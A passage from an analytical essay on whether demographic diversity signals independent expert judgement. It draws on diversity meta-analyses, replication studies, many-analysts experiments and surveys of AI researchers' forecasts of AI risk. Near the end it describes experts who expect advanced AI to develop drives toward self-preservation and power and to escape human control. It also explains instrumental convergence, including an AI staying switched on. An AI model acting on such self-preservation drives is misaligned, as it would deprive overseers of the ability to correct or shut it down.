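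A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each trader's valuation is a weighted average of their own estimate and an early market price. The errors in the price and in everyone's own estimates are unrelated and have the same variance. If w is the weight on the price, the correlation between two traders' errors is

r = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

If traders give the price half the weight, the correlation is 0.5, and even a huge market is equivalent to only two independent traders. If they give it a quarter of the weight, the correlation falls to 0.1 and the limit rises to ten. A moderate change in how much people trust each other can therefore greatly change how much their agreement is worth.

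If less copying is the right explanation, ethnic diversity made the traders' judgements more independent even though no group knew anything the others did not. This supports using demographic diversity as a proxy and answers the objection that diversity can help only when it brings different evidence or ways of thinking.

Unlike scientists forming a consensus, the traders all had complete and correct information, so they lost nothing by ignoring each other. Scientists each hold only part of the evidence, so those who distrust their colleagues may miss something important. The experiment also could not test whether a mixed group would resist misleading evidence. If all the traders had received the same false figures, even those who calculated carefully and copied nobody would have reached the same wrong price.

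It is also unclear whom experts regard as similar to themselves. *Hidden figures* (Peters 2021), a paper about the effects of noticing diversity in science, includes "mathematician" among the social identities that people adopt. Two machine-learning researchers from different continents may trust each other readily because they share a profession and had similar training. If so, mixing nationalities on a panel would prevent less copying than mixing ethnicities did among strangers in a laboratory. Steel and colleagues also note that distrust between groups can fade as people work together, so the effect may wear off.

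Steel and colleagues suggest exploring these questions with simulations. Kevin Zollman's argument for limiting the exchange of information comes from models of scientists as a network, in which fewer connections also slow learning. One could divide such a network into social groups whose members trust their own group more. Steel and colleagues expect distrust between groups to work much like having fewer connections, although the result may depend on the groups' sizes and their members' positions in the network. If so, distrust would protect a field against some premature agreement but slow its learning.

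It is unclear how well the market result would replicate. Steel and colleagues wrote in 2019 that explanations of this kind rested on a relatively small part of diversity research, and that they knew of no tests on scientific teams. *Mere Membership in Racially Diverse Groups Reduces Conformity* (2018) provides some support for the mechanism, reporting three studies in which people conformed less in racially diverse groups than in uniform ones. The second study repeated the result online, without the social cues of a face-to-face meeting. The third found less conformity even when a diverse group included one other white member. White participants in uniform groups were more likely to reconsider their first decision after learning how the others had responded. These studies measured copying more directly than the market experiment did, but they did not test whether less copying leads to better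 prices.

Copying within a uniform group does not always make its judgements worse. *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* found that the accuracy of crowds did not fall despite partisan bias. This contradicts theories of political polarisation, which predict that people who communicate only with members of their own party will become more extreme and less accurate. People in a uniform group may still learn from those who know more, and this gain can outweigh the loss of independence.

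### Expecting disagreement

Steel and colleagues describe another way visible diversity might help. People who notice that their group is mixed may expect disagreement, and so prepare more thoroughly and examine the information more carefully, whether or not anyone actually disagrees.

Peters reviews several experiments that fit this idea. White jurors on racially diverse mock juries brought up more facts about the case, made fewer errors and noticed more missing evidence than white jurors on all-white juries. In another experiment, white students discussed a controversial issue in a group where one member held a minority opinion. The essays they wrote afterward showed more sophisticated reasoning if that member was black rather than white. People also prepared less thoroughly for a meeting when they expected the group to be demographically uniform.

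These results mostly support the claim that diversity improves inquiry. They also have some bearing on independence, because a juror who has examined the evidence carefully is less likely to agree merely because others do. But the jurors still share the same evidence, and while they may notice that something is missing, they can't supply it just by being careful.

This mechanism depends on what people expect, so it could work even when their expectations are wrong and fail when real differences are hidden. Peters notes that religion, politics and sexual orientation are often hard to see, and many people conceal them at work. Two researchers with opposite political views might assume they agree and prepare accordingly. An outsider who judges a group by a list of genders and nationalities would also miss these differences.

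Members' expectations of one another can also harm a diverse group's performance. Peters cites a study by van Dijk and colleagues of 97 diverse teams whose members expected women to do better at emotional tasks than at mathematical ones and men to do the opposite. When these expectations were inaccurate, people who seemed more competent than they were had too much influence. Sharing and discussing information then made the teams perform worse, because the discussion concentrated on less reliable contributions. A panel can therefore look diverse and discuss its evidence at length while a few members determine the outcome.

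Differences in opinion can help most directly when they concern the subject itself. Heterodox Academy, which promotes a range of viewpoints in universities, summarises a study of Wikipedia by Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019). Teams of editors with opposed political views wrote better articles on politics, social issues and science than politically uniform teams or teams of moderates. Their debates were more competitive, but also longer, more constructive and more focused on substance. Editors were not randomly assigned to articles, so other differences between the teams or their topics may explain part of the result. The study concerns political diversity, which a count of men and women would not reveal.

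### The performance of working teams

Laboratory groups are usually short-lived, and their members have little at stake. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, combined results from 615 reports, almost all about real teams at work. They searched in 13 languages, included unpublished research and collected 2,638 correlations between a team's diversity and its performance. A correlation of 1 would mean that performance rose in a straight line with diversity, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the two had no linear relationship.

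| Diversity | Average correlation with performance | 95 per cent confidence interval | Most common measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | .014 | .001 to .026 | Gender, age |
| Cognitive | .020 | .001 to .039 | Level of education, type of degree |
| Job-related | .042 | .025 to .058 | Length of service, role |

All three average correlations are positive but extremely small. If demographic diversity and performance are normally distributed with a correlation of .014, the more demographically diverse of two randomly chosen teams would perform better about 50.4 per cent of the time. The figure would be 50.6 per cent for cognitive diversity and 51.3 per cent for job-related diversity. Wallrich and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a correlation below .1 as too small to matter, and all three are clearly below that.

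The correlations vary a good deal around these averages. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80 per cent of the true correlations for demographic diversity lie between −.18 and .21. In the same kind of bet, this means winning 44 per cent of the time at the low end and 57 per cent at the high end. Some kinds of team may therefore gain noticeably from demographic diversity while others lose, but the researchers could explain only a little of the variation. Unlike demographic diversity, cognitive and job-related diversity correlated more strongly with performance when tasks were complex, though these correlations were still below .1.

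In the meta-analysis, cognitive diversity did little better than demographic diversity. But it was measured mostly by level of education and type of degree, which are themselves proxies for how people think. The meta-analysis therefore compares one set of rough proxies with another, and we can infer little from it about teams whose members really do use different evidence.

Wallrich and colleagues suspect that diversity helps when it brings distinct bodies of knowledge, which would explain why nationality is sometimes informative. Variety in degrees, roles and nationalities had small but statistically significant links with performance, while variety in age, ethnicity, level of education and values did not. However, variety in gender and length of service also had significant links, which the researchers admit do not quite fit this explanation. They suggest that firms with more women may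 make better use of the available talent, but that would not make the employees' judgements more independent.

Research and development teams are the closest match to groups of scientists. Their average correlation between diversity and performance was .058, compared with .020 for other teams. The difference came mainly from job-related diversity rather than cognitive diversity. This gives some support to choosing people with different professional roles, but the link is weak even here.

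The meta-analysis may overestimate or underestimate the true effect of demographic diversity. Nearly all the data are correlations, so a successful firm may have become diverse because it could afford to recruit widely. Significant negative results for demographic diversity also seemed to be only about a third as likely to be published as expected, so the average of .014 may be too high. But a straight-line correlation can miss benefits that appear only at moderate levels of diversity. Of the 534 English-language reports, only 33 tested for curved relationships, and almost all of those used methods that could not show whether more diversity eventually did harm or merely stopped helping.

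More fundamentally, a team's performance does not measure how independent its members' judgements are. A team that writes a plan or runs a company produces one joint result, which cannot show whether its members would have made the same mistakes separately. Members of a demographically mixed team could judge more independently but communicate less well, so that the team performs no better than a uniform one. An average difference in performance close to zero does not rule this out.

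The teams were also rarely experts judging a disputed fact. Nearly half of the results concerned managers, mostly those at the top of their organisations, and common measures of success included profits and supervisors' ratings. To test the independence claim on experts judging disputed facts, researchers would need each expert's separate answers to questions that have since been settled. They could then compare how strongly errors correlate between experts from the same demographic group and between experts from different groups.

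## What publication records and repeated analyses show

Research in biology comes close to such a test. Many laboratories have published on whether a particular drug makes human cells use a particular gene more or less, and a large automated experiment has since measured thousands of the same effects. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, used that experiment to check which published claims hold up. They measured how far the papers behind each claim shared authors, methods and earlier sources, but did not look at the researchers' gender or nationality.

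### Which claims about drugs and genes hold up

The claims came from a database whose curators record findings from journals. Each claim is that a drug increases or decreases the expression of a gene, for example that benzo(a)pyrene decreases the expression of SLC22A3. The automated experiment, LINCS L1000, covered 51,292 of these claims, from 3,363 articles. It tested each drug on various cell types, at various doses and for various lengths of time. Danchev and colleagues counted a claim as replicated if the combined result was in the claimed direction.

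The published claims were right 55.6 per cent of the time, when guessing would be right about half the time. The figure rose to 60.4 per cent for effects that were consistent across the experimental conditions, and the researchers used only these from then on. Claims that mostly rested on one paper replicated 19 per cent more often than chance would predict, and claims with very strong support, from about seven papers on average, replicated 45.5 per cent more often than chance. If chance is about 50 per cent, the success rates were roughly 60 and 73 per cent. Agreement between papers is therefore some evidence in this field that a claim will replicate.

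Some agreement between papers is much weaker evidence than it seems. Two papers on the same claim agreed 98.9 per cent of the time if they shared an author and 88.9 per cent of the time if they did not, so disagreement was about ten times as common between separate teams. A laboratory that repeats its own experiment may get the same result for good reasons, since it probably uses similar cells and doses.

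To measure this kind of dependence, Danchev and colleagues calculated an overlap for every pair of papers on a claim, which is the number of authors on both papers divided by the number on either. The independence score is then

independence = 1 − (sum of the overlaps) / (number of pairs)

Suppose three papers support a claim. The first two have four authors each and share two of them, so their overlap is 2/6, or 1/3. The third shares no authors with either. The score is 1 − (1/3)/3, or 0.89. The same formula works for shared methods and shared references. A separate measure, centralisation, is high when a few people write most of the papers on a claim and everyone else writes only one.

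The researchers then checked how well each measure predicted replication for the 2,493 claims that had support from several papers and consistent effects in the experiment. The odds ratios below compare the highest value of each measure in the sample with the lowest.

| Feature of the papers on a claim | Odds ratio for replication | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the literature | 23.2 | 9.1 to 59.3 |
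| Independence of authors | 6.3 | 4.1 to 9.8 |
| Independence of methods | 6.3 | 3.4 to 11.5 |
| Independence of references | 5.5 | 2.6 to 11.8 |
| Centralisation | 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.48 |

An odds ratio of 6.3 means that if a claim with the least independent authors had a 40 per cent chance of replicating, one with the most independent authors would have an 81 per cent chance. When the researchers put all the measures into one model, support and centralisation accounted for most of what the other measures had predicted. Teams that share authors also tend to share methods and reading, so it is hard to say which kind of sharing matters most.

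Among claims with many supporting papers, those from decentralised communities had about a 45 per cent higher predicted probability of replicating than those from centralised ones. A widely supported claim that only a centralised community had studied was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper. This roughly fits Goldman's argument about the guru, although the researchers in these communities, unlike the guru's followers, published experiments of their own.

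Claims were not randomly assigned to communities, so the pattern has at least two possible explanations. Close collaborators may repeat each other's mistakes. Alternatively, outside researchers may try to reproduce a false claim, fail, and never publish the failure, leaving only the original group's papers in the literature. In the second case, independence does not improve anyone's research, but independent confirmation is still a good sign to someone judging a claim, because false claims seldom receive it. The difference matters more to funders. Amaral (2022) suggests limiting the research money each scientist can control and the number of manuscripts they can submit each year, which would improve reliability only if concentration is part of the cause.

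Rzhetsky and Evans did a similar analysis in 2022 with Alexander Belikov, this time of claims that one gene affects another. They used two computer programs to extract the claims from abstracts and again tested them against data from LINCS L1000. The resulting model ranked a correct claim above an incorrect one about three times in four. Claims were less likely to replicate when most of the papers on them came from one research community, or when the papers shared authors, institutions and references. Journal reputation and institutional status made no difference, whereas in the 2019 study claims from prominent journals had replicated somewhat more often. Belikov and his coauthors conclude that socially diverse research is the most likely to replicate, but by this they mean research by unconnected groups of authors, not groups that differ in gender or ethnicity.

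The second study also adds less to the first than its different subject suggests, because both relied on the same experimental programme. They also share two of their three authors, an overlap of 2/4 on the first study's own measure. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* gives reason to doubt that anyone can yet judge replicability well across science from features of the literature. It describes three artificial intelligence systems that used different approaches to predict experts' assessments of claims from a large dataset. The systems matched the overall pattern of human judgements modestly well but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that did not.

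Claims about drug effects on genes are unusually easy to check, because each has a direction and a machine can test thousands of them. Few claims about the risks of AI are as easy to check. The reasoning behind the independence score does not depend on the subject, but the odds ratios could be very different in other fields.

### What authors' demographics predict

Several large studies have related authors' demographics to the content of their papers. Nielsen, Andersen and colleagues (2017), in *One and a half million medical papers reveal a link*, examined whether studies of particular diseases took account of sex or gender, for instance by analysing women's and men's results separately. Studies with more women among their authors were more likely to do this, even after the researchers adjusted for country, disease and area of medicine.

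Women may notice the need for such analysis more often, but the researchers did not claim to have shown this. According to Medical Xpress (2017), they thought women might be drawn to areas where sex and gender are already considered important. Nielsen added that more attention to these subjects might bring more women into the research. Either way, the finding is based on a huge number of ordinary papers rather than a few selected historical cases.

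*Intersectional inequalities in science* (Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues, 2022) looked at race and gender together among US authors. The leading topics for black women included "equality promotion" and "social identity". Latino authors were more likely than others to write about racial disparities. White men were common across all topics, which the researchers interpret as a sign that these men have more freedom to choose what to study. If so, some of the pattern may reflect where people can get jobs and funding rather than what they notice or care about.

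These findings support the claim that social position affects which questions researchers ask. They do not show that it makes researchers' answers to the same question more independent. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in men and 2 points in women. If twenty teams test it on equal numbers of men and women and don't separate the results by sex, they will all report an average fall of about 6 points. If female researchers are more likely to separate the results, a field with more women is more likely to discover that the drug does little for female patients. That discovery would be valuable, but it answers a different question, and the twenty estimates of the average effect are only as independent as they were before.

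The distinction is less sharp for broad claims. Whether a drug is safe depends on its effects in women, older people and people who take other medicines, so experts' agreement that it is safe deserves more trust if someone has studied all of these. Authors' demographics can be a rough sign of how many such questions researchers have studied, but an outsider can also look directly for studies of the drug's effects in women.

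Two studies of library and information science are more relevant to independence because they cover methods as well as topics. *Gender Differences in Research Topic and Method Selection* (2026) classified about 5,300 papers from three leading journals, of which 39 per cent had a woman as first author. The share of women differed significantly from that average in 14 of 17 topics. Women were overrepresented among users of 8 of the 16 methods, and men among users of 3. *Gender Differences in Research Topic and Method Convergence among Collaborating Scholars* (2026) found, in 25,204 papers, that women's collaborative research was more varied in topics and methods.

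This is some of the best evidence for treating gender as a proxy for method. However, a researcher's topic often determines the method, so some of these differences may just reflect differences in topic. In samples this large, even small differences can also be statistically significant. If 500 papers use a certain method, the share of women only has to differ from the average by about 4 percentage points to be significant.

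Even a big difference in preferences would increase independence less than one might expect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a field has two methods, and that 60 per cent of women but 40 per cent of men use the first. Two men will use the same method 52 per cent of the time, and a man and a woman 48 per cent of the time.

| Panel of ten | Pairs who use the same method |
|---|---|
| Ten men | 52 per cent |
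| Five men and five women | 50 per cent |
| Five users of each method | 44 per cent |

Choosing members by gender gives only about a quarter of the gain from choosing them by method, because people of the same gender use such varied methods. Gender would have to predict method much more accurately to give a larger share.

Errors in classifying people add to the uncertainty. Most studies on this scale infer gender from first names and race from surnames or full names. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026), which used name-based software, notes that this software measures the gender other people would perceive, not the author's identity, and leaves out anyone whose name is androgynous or unknown to it. Kozlowski and Monroe-White acknowledge that their method allowed only two genders, could not identify Native American authors and covered only the United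 States. Random errors usually make real differences look smaller, while errors that are more common for some groups can distort the comparison in either direction. Perceived gender may still be the right measure when the mechanism is how colleagues treat someone, but it is less suitable when the mechanism is the person's own experience.

### When many teams analyse the same data

Publication records combine differences in data, topic and method. Since the 2010s, several groups of researchers have isolated differences in method by giving many teams the same dataset and question. Because the teams share the same evidence, any differences between their results must come from how they analyse it.

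Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many analysts, one data set*, asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams' estimates ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction and nine did not. Other participants' ratings of the quality of each analysis did not explain the differences. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reviews a later study of brain scans in which 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses and no two teams prepared the images in the same way.

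*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough attempt to explain such differences. In this study, 161 researchers in 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams received survey data from up to 31 countries. Everyone who finished became a coauthor whatever they found, so nobody had an incentive to produce a striking result.

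The teams submitted 1,253 usable statistical models, no two identical. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17 per cent were significantly positive, and the rest did not differ significantly from zero. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged it untestable with the data in 12.

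Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 decisions and traits, each shared by at least three teams, and tried to predict the results from them. The design of the analysis explained 2.6 per cent of the total variance in the estimates and researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2 per cent, while about 95 per cent remained unexplained. The model explained more of the variance between teams, but still left 82 per cent of it unexplained.

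In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses rather than one. They could choose among measures of immigration and among six policy areas, and there is no reason to expect immigration to affect attitudes to pensions and housing equally. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answer that they wanted to reproduce a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that might be suitable for testing it. Some of the spread does come from an imprecise question, but experts also disagree about imprecise questions outside experiments.

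The small percentages do not show that methods hardly matter either. In later simulations, single choices had little effect on the results in this dataset, but combinations of choices explained much of the variation. These estimates also depend heavily on the number of teams. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), which gave the immigration task to AI agents, reanalysed the human results for comparison. With only 20 of the human teams, 15 design decisions seemed to explain about 81 per cent of the variance between teams. The paper treats this figure as unstable and inflated, and uses the full set of teams instead.

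For an outsider, the spread of results has a limited meaning. Suppose that each team's error has two parts, one from faults in the shared data, with variance D, and one from the team's own analysis, with variance A. If the teams' own errors are unrelated, the correlation between two teams' errors is

r = D / (D + A)

The table gives two invented cases for 73 teams. D is 100 in both.

| | Similar analyses (A = 25) | Very different analyses (A = 900) |
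|---|---|---|
| Correlation between errors | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Variance of one team's error | 125 | 1,000 |
| Variance of the average's error | 100.3 | 112.3 |
| Effective number of teams | 1.2 | 8.9 |

The teams with very different analyses are much more independent, but their average is slightly less accurate. Their effective number is higher only because each team alone is so unreliable that averaging helps a great deal. In both cases, faults in the data keep the variance of the average above 100. The spread of the teams' answers can be used to estimate A but not D. Even if all 73 teams had agreed, showing that the conclusion did not depend on the choice of method, it would still have depended on the survey.

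### Politics, and the traits nobody tested

Breznau and colleagues measured researchers' expertise in the subject and in statistics, their attitudes to immigration, and their belief in the hypothesis. None of these was significantly associated with the results. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the same experiment in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* and reached a different conclusion about attitudes. They argued that the first analysis had hidden the effect of ideology by controlling for the design of each model. If researchers' politics affect their results by influencing how they design an analysis, comparing only researchers who used the same design removes that effect.

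Without those controls, but with adjustments for discipline, skill, experience and team size, teams that favoured immigration reported more positive effects of immigration on support for social policies than teams that opposed it. The difference was equivalent to moving from the 16th percentile of the estimates to the 63rd. Five design choices accounted for about two-thirds of it, including the selection of countries and whether to measure immigration as a total or a yearly flow. Other participants rated the models without knowing whose they were, and gave lower marks to those of both camps than to those of moderate teams.

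Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reply that this result depends on a coding error. The way Borjas and Breznau grouped disciplines effectively excluded four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis, and the association is no longer significant once those teams are included. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, the critics ran 84 models and found no significant association in 81. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, maintain that the critics have no new evidence and note that their original paper already acknowledged its small sample and other limits.

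The critics seem to have the better case. Only nine teams opposed immigration, and the two camps' average estimates were close before the adjustments, at 0.014 and −0.019. Four teams can easily change the result in a sample like that. It is also not obvious which finding a supporter of immigration should want. One reader of the blog post remarks that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for welfare. The experiment therefore neither establishes an effect of politics nor rules out a moderate one. But the argument about controls is sound regardless of this case, because if gender or nationality affects results through the choice of method, a study that holds method constant will miss that effect.

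Neither analysis included gender, ethnicity or nationality among the researchers' traits, so demographics could explain more than the 1.2 per cent. Team members' demographics could not account for differences between models from the same team, but they might account for some of the large unexplained differences between teams. On immigration policy, a researcher's opinion of immigration would plausibly matter more than their gender, and even the effect of opinion is disputed. Whether a researcher is an immigrant could also matter, but most participants worked at European universities, so the study may not have included enough variety to find out.

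Experiments with AI systems can show how much analyses vary without any demographic differences. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), large numbers of AI analysts each tested the same hypothesis on the same data, including the data on football referees. The experimenters varied which language model did the analysis and how they framed its instructions. Experimenters can therefore assign a possible common cause at random, which is much harder with human training or nationality. Researchers from many countries may also acquire a new source of shared error if they all give their data to one model.

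Researchers could use existing projects to test whether demographic diversity indicates independence. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five people independently reanalysed the data behind one claim from each of 100 published studies. That gives at least ten pairs of analysts per claim, or at least 1,000 pairs in all. If pairs of the same gender or nationality tended to get more similar results than mixed pairs, a demographically mixed group would be a sign of varied methods, at least in the social sciences. The comparison would need to let the choice of method vary.

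## What makes experts on AI risk agree or differ

Most predictions about the dangers of AI can't be checked yet, so it is too early to compare experts' errors, but surveys can already show which experts tend to hold similar opinions. In these surveys, women who work on AI are less optimistic about it than men, and researchers educated in Asia expect it to advance faster than their colleagues do. Both findings somewhat support using demographic diversity as a sign of independence. But experts of every background also respond to the same news, arguments and test results.

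AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the longest series of surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on its 2022 and 2023 rounds. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of experts for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked a smaller group which ideas about AI risk they knew and which they believed.

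| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | People invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15 per cent | Authors from six leading AI conferences and journals |
| Pew, 2024 | 1,013 | 12 per cent | Authors and speakers in the US from 21 AI conferences |
| Field | 111 | 10 per cent | Mostly authors from one large conference, NeurIPS |

AI Impacts has since published a 2024 round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle calls the technology "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

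Most of the people invited to these surveys did not answer, and those who did may have unusual opinions. AI Impacts tried to limit this problem by paying respondents $50 and keeping its invitations vague. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, reports in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* that people who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5 per cent chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else. Worried researchers may have been keener to take part, but they did not produce that median. But all three surveys in the table invited NeurIPS authors, so they partly sampled the same community.

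### The gap between men and women

Pew asked experts whether AI's impact on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive or negative. A positive impact was expected by 63 per cent of the men but only 36 per cent of the women. Women were about twice as likely as men to expect a negative impact (23 against 12 per cent) or an equally positive and negative one (36 against 19 per cent). Men were also more optimistic about AI's effects on medical care, schools, the economy and the environment.

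A gap like this can be turned into a rough estimate of how much more alike two experts' answers are when they share a trait. If each group's average answer includes an effect peculiar to that group, sharing a group adds about this much to the correlation:

extra correlation = (gap² / 2) / (gap² / 2 + w)

Here w is the average variance of answers within a group. The table applies the formula to Pew's figures, with a small allowance for sampling error.

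| Trait and opinion | Shares who hold the opinion | Extra correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gender: AI will be good for the US | Men 63 per cent, women 36 per cent | 0.13 |
| Employer: AI will be good for the US | Companies 63 per cent, universities 55 per cent | 0.01 |
| Employer: little or no confidence that companies will use AI responsibly | Companies 39 per cent, universities 60 per cent | 0.08 |

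The earlier example of 100 experts used an invented figure of 0.02 for sharing a demographic group. Replacing it with 0.13 makes the demographic mix matter more. If all the experts use the same body of evidence, the effective number of experts is 2.4 for a single-sex group and 2.8 for an even mix of men and women. A second body of evidence would raise the number for the single-sex group to 3.6. If the gap in opinions reflects a gap in errors, gender would be a useful sign of independence on this question, and a better one than employer.

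Differences between male and female experts' opinions of AI may not show that the two groups have independent evidence. Whether AI will be good for a country depends partly on how one weighs benefits to some people against harms to others, so a man and a woman could agree about everything AI will do and still answer differently. Pew found that 81 per cent of male experts and 64 per cent of female experts expected AI to benefit them personally. These answers could all be correct, because each expert was answering about their own life.

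Some of the gap may arise because male and female experts have seen different evidence. Pew's list of conferences ranged from technical and business meetings to ones on ethics and fairness. If women are more common in research on fairness, they will have read more about AI systems that treat people unfairly. McClain and colleagues' tables compare all the men with all the women, so they cannot show whether the gap exists among experts in the same specialism. Among female experts, 27 per cent thought that AI designers take women's views into account, compared with 50 per cent of male experts. The women may have noticed failures that the men missed, as Longino's account would predict.

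Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic (1997), in *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists*, found a similar pattern among physical scientists, with women judging the risks of nuclear technology to be greater than men did. Ignorance of science is therefore a poor explanation for women's greater concern. Pew's results also support this, since the gap between men and women in optimism about AI was 27 percentage points among experts and only 10 among the public. A gap that appears for two such different technologies probably has a general cause, such as values or trust in the institutions that control them, rather than a particular piece of evidence about AI. Neither survey can show whether men or women judged the risks more accurately.

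Whether female or male experts are more worried about AI also seems to depend on the question. In the AI Impacts survey, women generally gave lower probabilities to extreme outcomes, both good and bad. This fits the large share of women in Pew's survey who expected an equal mix of good and bad. Adding women to a panel might therefore make it more worried about AI's effects on schools and less worried about human extinction.

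Pew could not make a similar comparison for race. Only 2 per cent of its experts were Black and 5 per cent Hispanic, too few to report separately.

### Where researchers studied

The first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, found an even more striking difference between regions. It asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers from Asia gave it an even chance within 30 years, and those from North America within 74. The medians were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Neither researchers' seniority nor their citation counts predicted their answers.

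Grace and colleagues found the difference again in 2022 and 2023, although it now looks smaller. In 2023, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else. This is not quite the same comparison as in 2016, and forecasts in general had become shorter. The 2023 respondents as a whole expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence within 24 years, so a difference of 11 years is still large.

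The cause of this difference is less clear. Values are a less obvious explanation here than for Pew's question, because the survey asked when something would happen, not whether it would be good. The two groups are also unlikely to have read completely different research, since they published at the same conferences and many of the Asian respondents were studying or working outside Asia by 2016. The groups may have learned different expectations about technology at university or at home, or understood the definition differently, but the surveys did not test these explanations.

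Where researchers were educated is also related to their opinions about risk, but only on some questions. The median chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10 per cent among those educated in Asia and 5 per cent among those educated in Europe or North America. On a broader question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, the median probability of "extremely bad" outcomes was 5 per cent in every regional group. For extremely good outcomes, it was 15 per cent among those educated in Asia and 10 per cent among the others. Researchers educated in Asia seem to expect AI to be more powerful, rather than being more pessimistic about it.

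These results are the best evidence that the members of a geographically mixed panel would hold different opinions about AI's future. The survey recorded where people took their first degree, but the United Nations counts its panel members by nationality. If education causes the differences in opinion, panel members of many nationalities could still hold similar views because they learned the subject in the same few places.

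Even then, different forecasts can be wrong in the same direction. In 2023 the respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous such problems, appeared in November 2026. Researchers from several continents had contributed to a forecast that AI would become good at mathematics much later than it did.

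### How much depends on the wording

The wording of a question can change the answer more than the background of the person answering it. AI Impacts randomly gave people different versions of its questions. It asked some people how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to become as likely as not, and their answers implied a wait of 17 years. It asked others for the probability by certain dates, and their answers implied 34 years. It also asked some people when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The answers about occupations and tasks should be close, because an occupation is made up of tasks, but they were 69 years apart.

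| Comparison | Difference in the date given an even chance |
|---|---|
| First degree from Asia or from elsewhere | 11 years |
| 2022 survey or 2023 survey | 13 years |
| Giving a number of years or a probability | 17 years |
| All tasks or all occupations | 69 years |

Answers about extinction were also inconsistent. One group gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Another group gave a median of 10 per cent for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The second outcome is only one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Some of the apparent disagreement between experts may come from uncertainty about how to put a vague worry into numbers.

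Experts also use the same word for different outcomes. Many now state their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent loss of human control or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard way to calculate its probability. Two experts who both say 10 per cent may therefore disagree about how likely each of these outcomes is.

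Even the people who run a survey can misread its answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other experts. In an early summary, the institute reported that the experts saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the question had asked what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate could still have answered 23 per cent if they expected that share of the panel to call it rapid. According to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its wording after readers pointed this out.

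### What experts have read, and whom they work with

Field's survey suggests that experts' opinions about AI risk depend heavily on which ideas they know. Field describes two clusters of beliefs. Experts in one see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to believe that AI systems will not have goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is exaggerated. Experts in the other see future AI as an agent that people may be unable to control, and tend to expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and power.

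The first group was less familiar with research on AI safety. Overall, 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. It is central to many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous.

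People who know these ideas worry more, perhaps because the arguments are good and persuade those who read them, or perhaps because people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety. A field can also attract people who accept its main arguments and lose those who do not. Grace and colleagues point out the same difficulty in interpreting their own finding that people who had thought a lot about AI's social impacts gave a median extinction risk of 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for those who had thought little.

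Arguments that many experts share are a common cause of their views. If a hundred researchers worry about AI because of instrumental convergence, a mistake in that argument would undermine all of their conclusions. Sceptics share assumptions too. In Field's survey, 42 per cent of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about. If advanced AI arrives early, they will all have been wrong for the same reason. Sceptics who have never come across the main arguments for concern have not independently rejected them.

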